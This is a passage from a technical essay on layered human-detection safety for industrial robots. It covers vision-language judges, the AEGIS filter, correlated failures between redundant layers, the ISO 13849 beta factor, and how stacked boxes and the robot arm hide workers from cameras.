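where $u_{\text{vla}}$ is the command from the policy, $h$ is the gap between the two ellipsoids and $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which the gap changes. The filter picks the command closest to the policy's that satisfies the condition. A gap of 5 centimetres may shrink by at most 0.5 m/s, and a gap of 1 centimetre by at most 0.1 m/s. At zero it may not shrink at all, so the ellipsoids never overlap.

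Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not collide with the obstacle, under the stated assumptions that the safety assessment is accurate, the points are filtered precisely, and the ellipsoids enclose the whole obstacle and the whole gripper. The proof therefore covers only an obstacle that the model has named and the later steps have located correctly, and not anything else on the table.

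In Hu and colleagues' 1,600 simulated episodes, the policy alone avoided collisions 18.7% of the time when the arm could move but not rotate its gripper, and AEGIS raised this to 77.9%. With rotation, the figure rose from 17.1% to 68.9%. This is a large improvement for a filter that takes about a third of a millisecond per step, but collisions still occurred in 22% and 31% of episodes. Hu and colleagues attribute these mainly to perception errors: the model named the wrong obstacle, the detector located it badly, or the software removed too many points and made the modeled obstacle too small. Some collisions involved parts of the arm that the filter does not protect.

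The filter cannot detect such errors. It computes $h$ from the ellipsoid, so $h$ can stay well above zero while the gripper hits something else. GroundingDINO does not provide an independent check either, because it searches only for what the vision-language model has named. In the formula for the joint miss rate, the chance that the second layer misses an obstacle that the first has missed is close to 1. The exceptions are cases in which the arm swerves around one object and happens to avoid another.

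AEGIS would need changes before it could protect people. It handles one obstacle at a time, so it would not fit an ellipsoid around a second person. It also trims the 20% of points farthest from the centre, which are likely to include an outstretched arm, so it could remove the part of the body nearest the robot. Hu and colleagues leave fast-moving obstacles and protection for the whole robot arm to future work. An engineer could avoid the main dependence by giving the filter every occupied region in the depth map and using the vision-language model only to decide which objects the robot may touch. The model's mistakes would then matter only when it wrongly exempted an object.

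### Gemini Robotics ER 2 and people within a metre

Google directly tested how ER 2 responds to the presence of people. Hansen and Xu report that the model halts a humanoid when someone is nearby and restarts work by itself once the area is clear. Restarting is harder to make safe because "clear" means only that the model no longer detects anyone. The camera image can be the same whether a person has left or stepped behind a shelf. The same ambiguity affected the three-second rule in Pippera Badguna and colleagues' system.

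Google scored several models on a benchmark called Human Proximity. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, an article for the customer-service software company eesel, gives these results for a distance of one metre:

| Model | Human Proximity score |
|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 93.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 51.1% |

The ranking matches Hansen and Xu's statement that ER 2 outperformed its predecessor and other leading models. The jump from 51.1% is striking because Google had released ER 1.6 only about four months earlier. But a single percentage does not separate missed people from false alarms. Suppose half the test cases had a person within a metre. ER 2 would have missed 14% of those people if all its errors were misses, and none if all were false alarms. The score also does not show whether ER 2 misses the same people as a camera-based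 SSM system would.

Utomo reports that the streaming version of ER 2 accepts at most one image per second. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.6 metres between images, so someone could be outside the one-metre limit in one image and reach the robot by the next.

Parada rightly describes stopping when someone comes too close as "a key requirement in collaborative safety standards", but the standards also require evidence of how reliably the stop works. In its model card, Google DeepMind tells users not to use the robotics models for safety-critical work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death or injury. That rules out relying on ER 2 as the layer that keeps people safe. It could still be an extra layer above a safety-rated one, but it would add protection only if it detected people the rated layer had missed.

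In its published description of the humanoid demonstration, Google does not say which cameras supplied the model or whether another layer used them. The table separates the routes the designs definitely have from those that would depend on how an engineer combined the designs with SSM.

| System | Same camera | Same detector or depth map | Similar training | Same calibration, clock or computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
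| AEGIS | Yes | Yes, and the filter needs the model's answer | Possible | Possible |
| *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* | Yes | Yes | Possible | Yes for depth calibration |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible, but it usually runs on Google's servers |
| Chen and colleagues' judge | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Farooq and colleagues' models | Possible | Possible, through lidar distances | Possible | Possible |

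### Three small models on recorded robot runs

A shared input does less harm if the judge uses it much better than the human detector does. Farooq and colleagues tested whether three open models, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision, could recognise danger in recordings from mobile robots. The 34,912 frames came from indoor robots moving among people, a TIAGo robot avoiding obstacles, and a robot in outdoor crowds, and 1,419 of them were unsafe. Depending on the robot, "unsafe" meant contact or a distance below a limit of 0.35 to 0.6 metres. The models had to label each situation safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe.

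No configuration recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames, or about 15 of the 1,419. Qwen had the highest overall accuracy, between 71.7% and 73.4% when it received images alone. However, 71.6% of the frames were safe, so a program that always answered "safe" would have done almost as well.

The models were better at giving warnings. For each of 86 unsafe events, Farooq and colleagues counted an earlier label of "potentially unsafe" as a warning. They called a warning actionable if it left the robot enough time to react and brake but came no more than a set number of seconds earlier than necessary. With the longest limit, five seconds, the best configuration gave actionable warnings for 19 events. It warned too early for 49, too late for 11 and not at all for 7. Another configuration warned before 84 events, but only 18 of those warnings were actionable.

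Farooq and colleagues take this as evidence that the models can detect developing risks even if they fail to label the final moment. That is plausible, since blur and rapid camera movement may degrade the last frames before contact. But high coverage is weak evidence on its own, because a model that warned constantly would cover every event. The configuration that covered 84 events labelled only 54% of frames correctly, which is consistent with many needless warnings.

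The 1.06% recall measures how often the models labelled unsafe frames correctly, not how often they detected people. Of the 1,419 unsafe frames, 962 came from the TIAGo robot and were labelled by the distance to the nearest obstacle of any kind. The prompt did not give the distance limits, because Farooq and colleagues did not want to reveal how they had made the labels. A model could therefore detect a person half a metre away, call the situation "potentially unsafe", and get no credit. Recall also stayed at or below 1.06% when the prompt included the measured distance to obstacles. The models had the most relevant fact and still chose the wrong label, which points to a problem with judgement or with the definitions as much as with perception.

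The models also were not trained for the task, and they worked on recordings, so a warning could not slow the robot and prevent the event that followed. With 7 to 8 billion parameters each, they are small compared with the leading commercial models, which may behave quite differently. *LEASH* (2026), a study of safety gates for robots controlled by general-purpose models, found that four recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google became more cautious when real people were present. None safely completed the tasks of moving a cleaver around a hand or handing someone a small knife. In many trials the robot never began the required movement.

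These results are consistent. In *LEASH*, a person was part of the assigned task, so the models did not have to discover that someone was there. A model that is reluctant to hand over a knife may still fail to notice a worker who has come in for a roll of labels. The Human Proximity benchmark comes closer to testing whether models notice such a person.

### What the instruction can and cannot reveal

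Chen and colleagues removed either the image or the text to test how much their judges relied on each. They used equal numbers of safe and unsafe scenes. In the table, recall is the share of unsafe scenes the judge refused, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe scenes it refused.

| What the judge received | Recall, larger judge (Qwen3-VL-32B) | Recall, smaller judge (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | False alarm rate, larger judge | False alarm rate, smaller judge |
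|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and text | 0.833 | 0.867 | 0.138 | 0.150 |
| Text without the image | 0.916 | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.304 |
| Image without the text | 0.242 | 1.000 | 0.126 | 1.000 |

Adding the image to the text roughly halved the larger judge's false alarms but also lowered its recall from 0.916 to 0.833, so the judge approved some dangerous actions that it would have refused from the text alone. Given only the image, it refused 24% of unsafe scenes and 13% of safe ones, which is not much better than refusing at random. The smaller judge had perfect recall on images, but it also refused every safe scene, so its recall doesn't show that it can detect hazards.

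The text works so well because it usually describes the hazard. An instruction to insert a fork into a power strip is dangerous whatever the kitchen looks like. The image-only test is also harsher than it appears, because Chen and colleagues designed each unsafe scene to match a safe one as closely as possible, often changing little more than which object the robot should move and where. Without the instruction, a judge may have no way to know which of two actions the robot is about to take. The low recall shows that a high score with both inputs can depend heavily on the text, but it doesn't measure how well the judge detects people.

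Even the hazards to people in this benchmark are of that kind. The judge refused 93% of the unsafe scenes in the "personal" category, which includes handing a dangerous object to a baby. There the baby is the recipient named in the task. In the pallet cell, the instruction is to stack the next box, and it stays the same when the worker walks in. Let $H$ mean that someone has entered and $T$ be the text that the judge receives. If whoever wrote the text had no information about the visit, the text is equally likely with or without a visitor, so $P(T \mid H) = P(T)$ and

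$$P(H \mid T) = \frac{P(T \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(T)} = P(H).$$

Reading the instruction does not change the probability that someone is in the cell. A longer prompt could warn that workers often enter, but that warning would apply equally at every moment of the shift. The judge would have to either always refuse or rely on the image to tell when someone is there.

The text given to the judge can reveal the worker only if something else has detected him and updated the text. A door switch could add the line "one person in the cell", which would give the judge information that did not come from the camera. If the line comes from the SSM detector, it will read "people detected: 0" while the worker crouches behind the boxes. That could be worse than no line, because the judge might otherwise have treated the visible strip of his back as a possible sign of a person, but now it also has text indicating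 that nobody is there.

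## How much protection is lost when layers fail together

A judge and SSM can miss the same person because one uses the other's output, or because both find the same people hard to detect. In either case, the loss of protection depends on how often their misses coincide. Suppose the judge misses a share $p_1$ of the people who enter the cell and SSM misses a share $p_2$. If they fail independently, the joint miss rate is the product of the two:

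$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1 p_2.$$

With both miss rates at 1%, this is one person in ten thousand.

To correct the rule for overlap, write down a 1 for each encounter in which a layer misses the person and a 0 for each in which it does not. The correlation $\rho$ between the two layers' lists is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same people. The joint miss rate becomes

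$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If each layer misses 1% of people and $\rho = 0.6$, the joint miss rate is 0.0001 + 0.6 × 0.0099 = 0.00604. About 0.6% of people therefore go undetected by both layers, about 60 times the 0.01% expected if the layers failed independently. The table repeats the calculation for other correlations, with each layer still missing 1%.

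| Correlation $\rho$ | Joint miss rate | One joint miss in | Reduction in misses from adding the second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 10,000 encounters | 100-fold |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 5,000 | 50-fold |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 920 | 9-fold |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 330 | 3.3-fold |
| 0.6 | 0.60% | 170 | 1.7-fold |
| 1 | 1% | 100 | none |

Most of the benefit of a second layer disappears at correlations many researchers would call weak. If each layer has a 1% miss rate, adding the second reduces misses a hundredfold when their failures are independent, but only ninefold when the correlation is 0.1. Lowering both miss rates doesn't solve this if the correlation stays the same. At a correlation of 0.6, halving both rates to 0.5% also halves the joint miss rate, to 0.3%, whereas with independent layers it would fall to a quarter of its previous value.

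A low correlation can also be misleading when one layer is much better than the other. Suppose the judge misses 1% of people and SSM misses 10%, including everyone the judge misses. The joint miss rate is 1%, so SSM adds nothing to the judge, yet the correlation is only 0.30. It cannot be higher at these miss rates, because SSM also misses many people whom the judge detects. The more useful number is the chance that SSM misses a person whom the judge has missed, which is 100% here.

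### Hard cases without any link between the layers

Two layers can have correlated misses even if they share no equipment, software or training data. It is enough for some people to be hard for both layers to detect.

Suppose 1% of encounters are hard, perhaps because the person is crouching behind something. Each layer misses half of the people in hard encounters and 0.1% of the people in all others. Within each group, the layers fail independently. Each layer's overall miss rate is

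$$0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.001 \approx 0.6\%,$$

and the joint miss rate is

$$0.01 \times 0.5^2 + 0.99 \times 0.001^2 \approx 0.25\%.$$

Multiplying the overall miss rates would have predicted that both layers miss 0.0036% of people, but the true figure is about seventy times higher. The layers' misses have a correlation of 0.41 because both layers are more likely to miss people in hard encounters. About 83% of the judge's misses occur in these encounters, where SSM has an even chance of missing the person too. SSM therefore misses 42% of the people whom the judge misses, compared with 0.6% of people in general.

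Adding a third layer of the same kind would only halve the joint miss rate, to 0.125%. Making both layers perfect in ordinary encounters would lower each layer's miss rate from 0.6% to 0.5% but leave the joint miss rate at 0.25%, because almost all joint misses occur in hard encounters.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the general form of this argument at NASA. They studied N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. For each input $x$, they defined an intensity $\theta(x)$, the share of all programs that such teams might write that would fail on that input. If two teams are picked at random, the chance that both programs fail is the average of $\theta(x)^2$ over the inputs, which equals

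$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = \bar{p}^{\,2} + \mathrm{Var}(\theta),$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average failure rate. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so this is the only condition under which the product rule holds. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate it with two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the condition is chosen at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25. The coins do not influence each other at all.

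They had no data on how difficulty varies in real software, so they tried plausible distributions. In one, the average program failed on 0.02% of inputs, about 99% of inputs caused no program to fail, and even the hardest inputs made only a tenth of programs fail. Using five programs with a majority vote reduced failures by about two orders of magnitude, while the product rule predicted more than five. Getting below one failure in a billion took seventeen programs, not the five that the product rule predicted. Although the intensity was low throughout, the variation in difficulty made the prediction wrong.

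In other examples, adding programs made the system worse, because most programs failed on certain inputs and outvoted the rest. This does not apply to a robot that stops when any one layer detects a person, because adding a layer cannot remove detections, although it does add that layer's false alarms.

Eckhardt and Lee's result is an average over randomly chosen pairs, and they point out that a particular pair may fail on entirely different inputs. Engineers can try to build such a pair by choosing layers with different weaknesses. In the example above, suppose 1% of encounters are still hard for each layer, but no encounter is hard for both. Each layer still misses 0.6% of people, but the joint miss rate falls to 0.0011%, less than a third of what the product rule predicts. Layers with different hard cases can therefore have a lower joint miss rate than independent ones, which is a good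 argument for sensors that work on different physical principles.

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, which builds on Eckhardt and Lee's model, examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs less diverse. Two robot layers could become less diverse in the same way if their developers fixed them using the same recorded scenes, since both would still be weak on whatever the recordings left out.

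### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

The best-known test of the independence assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted only programs that passed 200 randomly generated tests. They then ran all 27 accepted programs on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

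The 27 programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and all but four gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates, a difference of about a hundred standard deviations. On each of two tests, eight programs failed.

Some pairs of programs overlapped much more than the average. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one of the Irvine programs failed on every one of those tests. If their failures had been independent, they would have shared about 0.3 failures. The Irvine program would have been useless as a backup for the Virginia one, even though the two programmers had never worked together. The correlation between the two programs' failures is only 0.59, because the Irvine program also failed on 613 tests that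 the Virginia program passed.

Knight and Leveson traced some shared failures to similar mistakes in geometry. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is false at limited numerical precision. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways, depending on which point is in the middle. The programmers seem to have made these mistakes independently because parts of the problem are easy to get wrong. Similarly, detectors trained in different laboratories may all miss crouching workers because they are hard to detect.

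The experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that the reliability of N-version programming could be lower than the independence calculation predicts, not that the method was useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The agent system, model and programming language varied, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the acceptance tests. In the million-test run, at least two programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

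Redundancy still helped. The average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three with a majority vote failed 131 times, and 68% of all possible groups never failed. This threefold reduction is worthwhile if programs are easy to generate, but a safety calculation that multiplied the programs' failure rates would predict a far larger one.

### Neural networks that fail on the same images

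Programs written by people fail because of faults in their logic, and it was unclear whether trained networks would behave the same way. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, tested this with small image-recognition networks that either identified handwritten letters or sorted tiny colour photographs into ten categories. They trained pairs of networks that shared or differed in their training images, architecture and method of setting the initial weights, and ran each combination ten times.

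Pairs of networks that differed only by chance variation in training had error correlations of 0.71 on letters and 0.73 on photographs. Changing the architecture or the initial weights made almost no difference. Training the two networks on separate images reduced the correlations to about 0.58 and 0.65, and pairs that differed in all three respects stayed at those levels. The letter networks were wrong about 10% of the time, so a correlation of 0.58 means that both were wrong on about 6.5% of images, compared with 1.1% if their errors were independent.

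The correlation between the two networks' errors also depended on their confidence. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images by how uncertain the networks were and calculated the correlation within each group. It fell to about 0.25 for the images the networks were most uncertain about, but was close to 1 for those they were most confident about, so the rare confident errors nearly always occurred together. Some of those images may have been mislabeled. But if the pattern holds for networks that detect people, a second network's confident agreement that nobody is there would be weak evidence that the first is right.

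The researchers also tried to reduce the correlation by penalizing a network during training for repeating another's mistakes. A strong penalty brought the correlation on letters below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty worked better, reducing the correlation to about 0.5 and raising the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point.

Giving networks different inputs reduced shared errors more than training them differently. In another experiment, five networks each classified a three-dimensional handwritten digit from a different angle, as a stand-in for different sensors. The average correlation between their errors was about 0.25. All five were wrong on roughly 3% of digits, compared with about 0.1% expected from their individual error rates if the errors were independent. The simulated sensors were more like five cameras than like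 a camera and a laser scanner. Gottschalk and colleagues note that even this correlation is far too high to greatly reduce the amount of testing needed.

### Correlated errors in recent vision-language models

The 2021 networks were far smaller than the models now used as judges. The closest recent evidence comes from tests in which several vision-language models answer the same questions about images.

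*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 open models from eight families, which are groups of models that share a design and often training data. On a standard set of 20,001 image questions, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. Switching to another supplier therefore reduced the overlap, but most of it remained. Based on the full pattern of correlations, the 17 models carried about as much information as three independent models.

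Commercial models also fail on many of the same questions. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) gave 17,056 image questions to small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and counted a question as failed only if a model got it wrong all three times. For each pair of models, both failed 32% to 37% of the questions that at least one failed. If two models fail equally often, each shares about half of its failures with the other. When two models failed the same question, another model that classified the errors assigned them the same cause, such as miscounting or failing to recognize an object, 71% to 76% of the time.

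Hou and colleagues also trained a predictor that took only the image and the question as input. Given one question that a commercial model had failed and one that it had answered correctly, the predictor rated the failed one as riskier about 80% of the time, without ever using the commercial model's output. This supports the shared-hard-cases explanation, because much of the risk could be predicted from the input before any of the three models had answered.

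*Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), by contrast, reports low error correlations between models of different architectures on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, and high correlations only between models of the same architecture. The subject matter may explain the difference. Errors on an exam can come from gaps in knowledge of subjects such as psychology or electronics, and these gaps vary between models, whereas detecting a half-hidden worker depends much more on what is in the image. If this guess is right, the results from ordinary photographs are the better guide for robots.

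Using more accurate models may not reduce these correlations. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of more than 350 text models and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard this happened 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the analysis accounted for shared developers and architectures. The measure does not transfer directly to detecting people, since two layers that both miss someone necessarily give the same wrong answer. But the result does suggest that as models improve, they share a larger proportion of their remaining errors.

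The closest figures for detecting people with two kinds of sensor come from self-driving cars. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-based and a lidar-based detector on the same scenes and recorded which labelled objects each one found. The table compares the rate at which both detectors missed an object with the product of their separate miss rates.

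| Objects | Camera detector misses | Lidar detector misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians at all distances | 57.9% | 50.8% | 29.4% | 37.1% | 0.31 |
| All objects within 10 metres | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.16 |

These correlations are much lower than those between models that use the same image, so using a different sensor clearly helps. Distance probably explains part of the remaining overlap for pedestrians, since someone far away covers few pixels and returns few laser points. Within 10 metres, which is closer to the range in a robot cell, the correlation is about half as large, but joint misses are still nearly twice as frequent as the product rule predicts. Both detectors are neural networks that must recognise the object and place it accurately, so the lidar figures do not apply to a safety scanner that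 reacts to any obstruction.

All these measurements come from systems with typical error rates between 10% and 50%, far higher than a safety layer should have. The correlation at a miss rate of 1% could be higher or lower. It would probably be higher if developers had eliminated the easy misses and left the hard ones, as in the example with hard encounters. A judge and a human detector also do different jobs, which may reduce the overlap in their errors. An engineer could reasonably start by assuming a correlation of 0.5 for two networks that share a camera, but would need measurements from the actual cell to justify a much lower value.

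### The beta factor and the common-cause score

Safety engineers already have a standard correction for common-cause failure in hardware. The beta factor, $\beta$, is the share of a channel's dangerous failures that disable the other channel as well. If each of two similar channels fails with probability $q$, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta q + (1-\beta)^2 q^2.$$

Suppose each channel fails dangerously once in 50 years of running and $\beta$ is 2%. A shared cause then disables both about once in 2,500 years. For small and equal failure rates, the formula with $\beta$ is almost the same as the one with $\rho$, because both give a joint rate that is roughly one layer's failure rate multiplied by a constant. They differ in how engineers obtain the constant.

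Under ISO 13849-1, the machinery standard that defines performance levels, engineers usually fill in a checklist worth up to 100 points instead of measuring the beta factor. Diversity, such as channels that use different technologies, earns 20 points, and physical separation of the signal paths earns 15. Protection against contamination and electromagnetic interference earns 25. The remaining points are for measures such as protection against overvoltage, tolerance of heat and vibration, failure analysis and staff training. A two-channel design needs at least 65 points, and the standard's reliability tables use a beta factor of 2% for designs that reach that score.

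This method is sensible for relays, wiring and processors, because the checklist covers the causes that make two of them fail at once. Using the same 2% for two layers that each miss 1% of people would give a joint miss rate of 0.03%. If their misses had a correlation of 0.6, the true rate would be twenty times higher. The checklist would not reveal this, because it doesn't cover whether two networks were trained on the same photographs or both have trouble detecting crouching workers. A design could earn the points for diversity by using different processors and cameras from different makers, and then run the same detection network on both.

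More fundamentally, no value of $\beta$ can account for a functional insufficiency, such as failing to recognise a person in a clear image. The standard's reliability calculation starts from the rate at which parts fail dangerously over time, and $\beta$ divides up that rate, which does not include functional insufficiencies. For software, the standard mainly sets requirements for how developers specify, write and test it. These help against programming errors, but a detection network can run exactly as programmed and still miss someone.

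Eckhardt and Lee argued in 1985 that hardware designers could often assume independent failures because they attributed failures mainly to each component ageing separately, not to a shared design mistake. A second camera protects against the first wearing out, but a second copy of a neural network gives no protection against the network's blind spots, because identical copies produce the same output from the same image.

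## People hidden from the camera

Occlusion, in which something blocks a camera's view of a person, makes an encounter hard for every layer that uses that camera. If a stack of boxes completely hides a worker, the image shows cardboard where the worker would have been. A better network could get no more information about the worker from the same frame, except perhaps from an indirect sign such as a shadow on the floor.

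With partial occlusion, part of the person is still in the image, so a better detector can help. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) also separates cases by whether objects in the scene, other people, or both hide the person. It counts the edge of the image as an object because the edge also cuts off part of the person. In a robot cell, the robot can also hide people, and it moves and often carries something large.

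### The floor behind a pallet

Suppose a camera hangs at height $H$ and looks down over a stack of boxes of height $h$. The far edge of the stack is a horizontal distance $D$ from the point below the camera. The lowest line of sight that clears the boxes passes over that edge and meets the floor a distance

$$L = \frac{D\,h}{H-h}$$

behind it. The camera cannot see anything below that line. A person of height $w$ is completely out of view up to $D(h-w)/(H-h)$ behind the stack. The table uses a camera 3.5 metres up and a far edge 3 metres away.

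| Height of stack | Hidden floor behind it | Where a worker crouching to 0.9 m is completely hidden | Where a standing worker of 1.75 m is completely hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.50 m | Nowhere | Nowhere |
| 1.0 m | 1.20 m | Within 0.12 m | Nowhere |
| 1.5 m | 2.25 m | Within 0.90 m | Nowhere |
| 2.0 m | 4.00 m | Within 2.20 m | Within 0.50 m |

The second row resembles the pallet cell, where a strip of the crouching worker's back was still visible. Another half metre of boxes hides that strip. The robot enlarges its own blind spot as it stacks boxes, so an engineer who checks the camera's view with an empty pallet will find it clear, but the boxes will block part of it by the end of the job.

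The protective separation distance in the earlier example was 2.0 metres, measured from the nearest part of the robot. When the arm sets a box on the far side of the pallet, its gripper is directly above the edge where the hidden floor begins. With a 1.5-metre stack, the camera sees none of the floor for 2 metres beyond that edge, although it would still see the head of someone standing there. With a 2-metre stack, a worker crouching anywhere in those 2 metres would not appear in the image.

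Raising the camera to 5 metres shrinks the hidden floor behind the 1.5-metre stack from 2.25 to 1.29 metres. Hanging the camera directly over the pallet would shrink it further, but the arm would then come between the lens and the floor.

### The arm, its load and other people

An object near the lens hides a patch of floor much larger than itself. If a camera hangs 3.5 metres above the floor and the arm lifts a box 0.6 metres wide to 1.5 metres below the lens, the box hides a patch 0.6 × 3.5 / 1.5 = 1.4 metres wide. At 1 metre below the lens, the patch grows to 2.1 metres.

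This kind of occlusion can be worst when the robot and the person are close together. A hand reaching under the load or behind the gripper is likely to be hidden. SSM then measures the distance to a more distant part of the body, as it does when a detector misses an arm.

People also hide each other. Joe Falco, an engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), told Tech Briefs that separation monitoring gets "pretty complicated" with several operators, such as when one stands close to another. How much this matters depends on where the camera is. If it is above the robot and faces outwards, a hidden person is usually farther from the robot than the person in front. But a camera at the edge of the cell that faces inwards may miss someone who is closer to the arm than the person it sees.

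### Detecting someone who is partly visible

In street scenes, *Occlusion for Free* (2026) found that a detector missed 27% of largely hidden pedestrians and 3% of fully visible ones. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that hiding any joint of the body significantly raised the miss rates of pedestrian detectors. It describes a typical case as a pedestrian behind a low, wide obstacle with only the head and upper body showing, and a loaded pallet can hide a person in the same way.

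These figures are for misses in single images. *GateTrace* (He, Yu and Wong, 2026) came closer to measuring whole encounters by studying programs that follow people through video and report each time someone crosses a line, such as the entrance to a stadium tunnel. In stadium footage, its system matched 103 of 129 crossings by clearly visible people, but only 40 of 138 by people who were mostly hidden.

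The stadium footage had no labels following each person from frame to frame, so He and colleagues used a public set of crowd videos that has them. Three trackers using the same detector reported 98% to 99% of crossings by people who were at least three-quarters visible, but 39% to 47% of crossings by people less than a quarter visible. The gap was wider on two further videos, where the same trackers reported between 19% and 33% of the low-visibility crossings. A tracker tuned on this set of videos did better, at 63% to 78%, still well below its results for visible people.

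Some of these people were visible enough for a human to follow. Two annotators reviewed a sample of the low-visibility crossings and agreed on 18 of them from the video alone. One of the three standard trackers missed eight of the 18, and the tuned tracker missed three. He and colleagues also gave a tracker hand-drawn boxes around people instead of the detector's boxes. It then reported 173 of 180 low-visibility crossings instead of 99, so most of the loss came from the detector's boxes, not the counting rules. The videos show crowds, not robot cells, and the percentages will not carry over to one worker behind a pallet. But the results are evidence that many misses last long enough to lose a whole crossing.

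Better detectors recover some of these people. *DensePed-Lite* (2026) presents a detector that accounts for uncertainty in its scoring to avoid discarding real people who are only slightly visible. In the paper's examples, the detector responds confidently to pedestrians behind obstacles where the baseline responds weakly or not at all. Loosening an existing system's rules helps less. When He and colleagues removed the final checks from the tuned tracker, most of its low-visibility misses remained, and the share of its reports that matched a real crossing fell from about 96% to 77%.

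Another approach is to warn that a person is partly hidden. *Occlusion for Free* compares two estimates of a pedestrian's distance from a single camera and treats disagreement as a sign of occlusion. Given one heavily hidden and one fully visible pedestrian, its score ranks the hidden one higher about 91% of the time. SSM could use such a warning to add a margin for a hidden arm. The warning applies only to people the detector has found, so it would not cover the 27% the detector missed.

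Few comparable measurements exist for vision-language judges, so an engineer has little basis for assuming that a judge would recognise a worker whom a detector has missed when only a strip of the worker's back is visible.

### Remembering someone who has passed out of sight

If the camera saw the worker walk behind the pallet, the software could keep a record that he is there. Tracking programs usually predict one position from the person's last speed and direction, but that prediction soon becomes useless for safety. After 1.25 seconds, someone walking at 1.6 m/s can be 2 metres from where the camera last saw him, in any direction the obstacles allow. To be safe, the software would have to record a growing region instead of a point, and keep it until a sensor showed that the region was empty.

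In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested whether V-JEPA 2, a model that Meta trained to predict hidden parts of video clips, had learned that hidden things continue to exist. They rendered scenes in which a ball moved in a straight line, withheld the strip of the image along its path, and had the model fill in the strip. They then compared the result with the model's representations of two complete scenes, identical except that the ball continued in one and vanished in the other.

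In the first step after the ball disappeared, the output of the middle of three model sizes was closer to the scene with the ball in 92% of cases. At the next step, 0.27 seconds later, this fell to zero. The smaller and larger models also lost the ball within 0.3 seconds. Results were better when the ball had stopped before disappearing, but the middle model's output was still closer to the scene with the ball in only 41% of cases on average. Copying the last visible image would have scored at least 97%.

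The result depends on how much of the rest of the image the model receives. When Xie and Alanwar also withheld 90% of the remaining image, as in the model's original training, the middle model kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, while the other two still lost it almost immediately. NVIDIA's Cosmos, a video model of a different design, kept a stationary hidden object for more than 2 seconds but lost one carried inside a moving box.

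Further training on videos in which part of the scene disappears partway through improved the model's memory. It then retained a stationary ball to the end of the 3.5-second test and a moving one for 1.1 seconds, but from 0.8 seconds on it mostly placed the moving ball where it had last been visible. That position would be right for a worker who crouches behind a pallet and stays there, but for one who keeps walking, the error would grow by 1.6 metres every second.

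These tests used balls and boxes, and V-JEPA 2 does not judge whether a robot is safe. Still, the results are a reason not to infer this kind of memory from a good benchmark score, because the same middle-sized model chose correctly in 84% of pairs on IntPhys-2019, which tests whether models can tell possible events from impossible ones. A judge that receives only the current image, like the one Chen and colleagues built, has no access to earlier frames.

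### Adding viewpoints and measuring what they cover

A second camera on the far side of the pallet would see the crouching worker. With several cameras, a person is out of sight only where all the hidden regions overlap. *Sensor Fusion for Human Safety in Industrial Workcells*, from Carnegie Mellon University, combines data from several kinds of 3D sensor in one map of the cell and divides that map into background, robots and people.

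Choosing where to put the sensors is harder than it looks, because the people and the robot keep changing what each one can see. Rozlivek, Svarny and Hoffmann (2023), in *Perirobot space representation for HRI*, simulated an RGB-D camera in 172 positions on the walls and ceiling around a robot, with five orientations in each. They divided the space into small cubes and compared what the camera reported with what was really there. Each cube could be occupied, free or unmonitored. One of their two scores was

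$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN + UF + UO},$$

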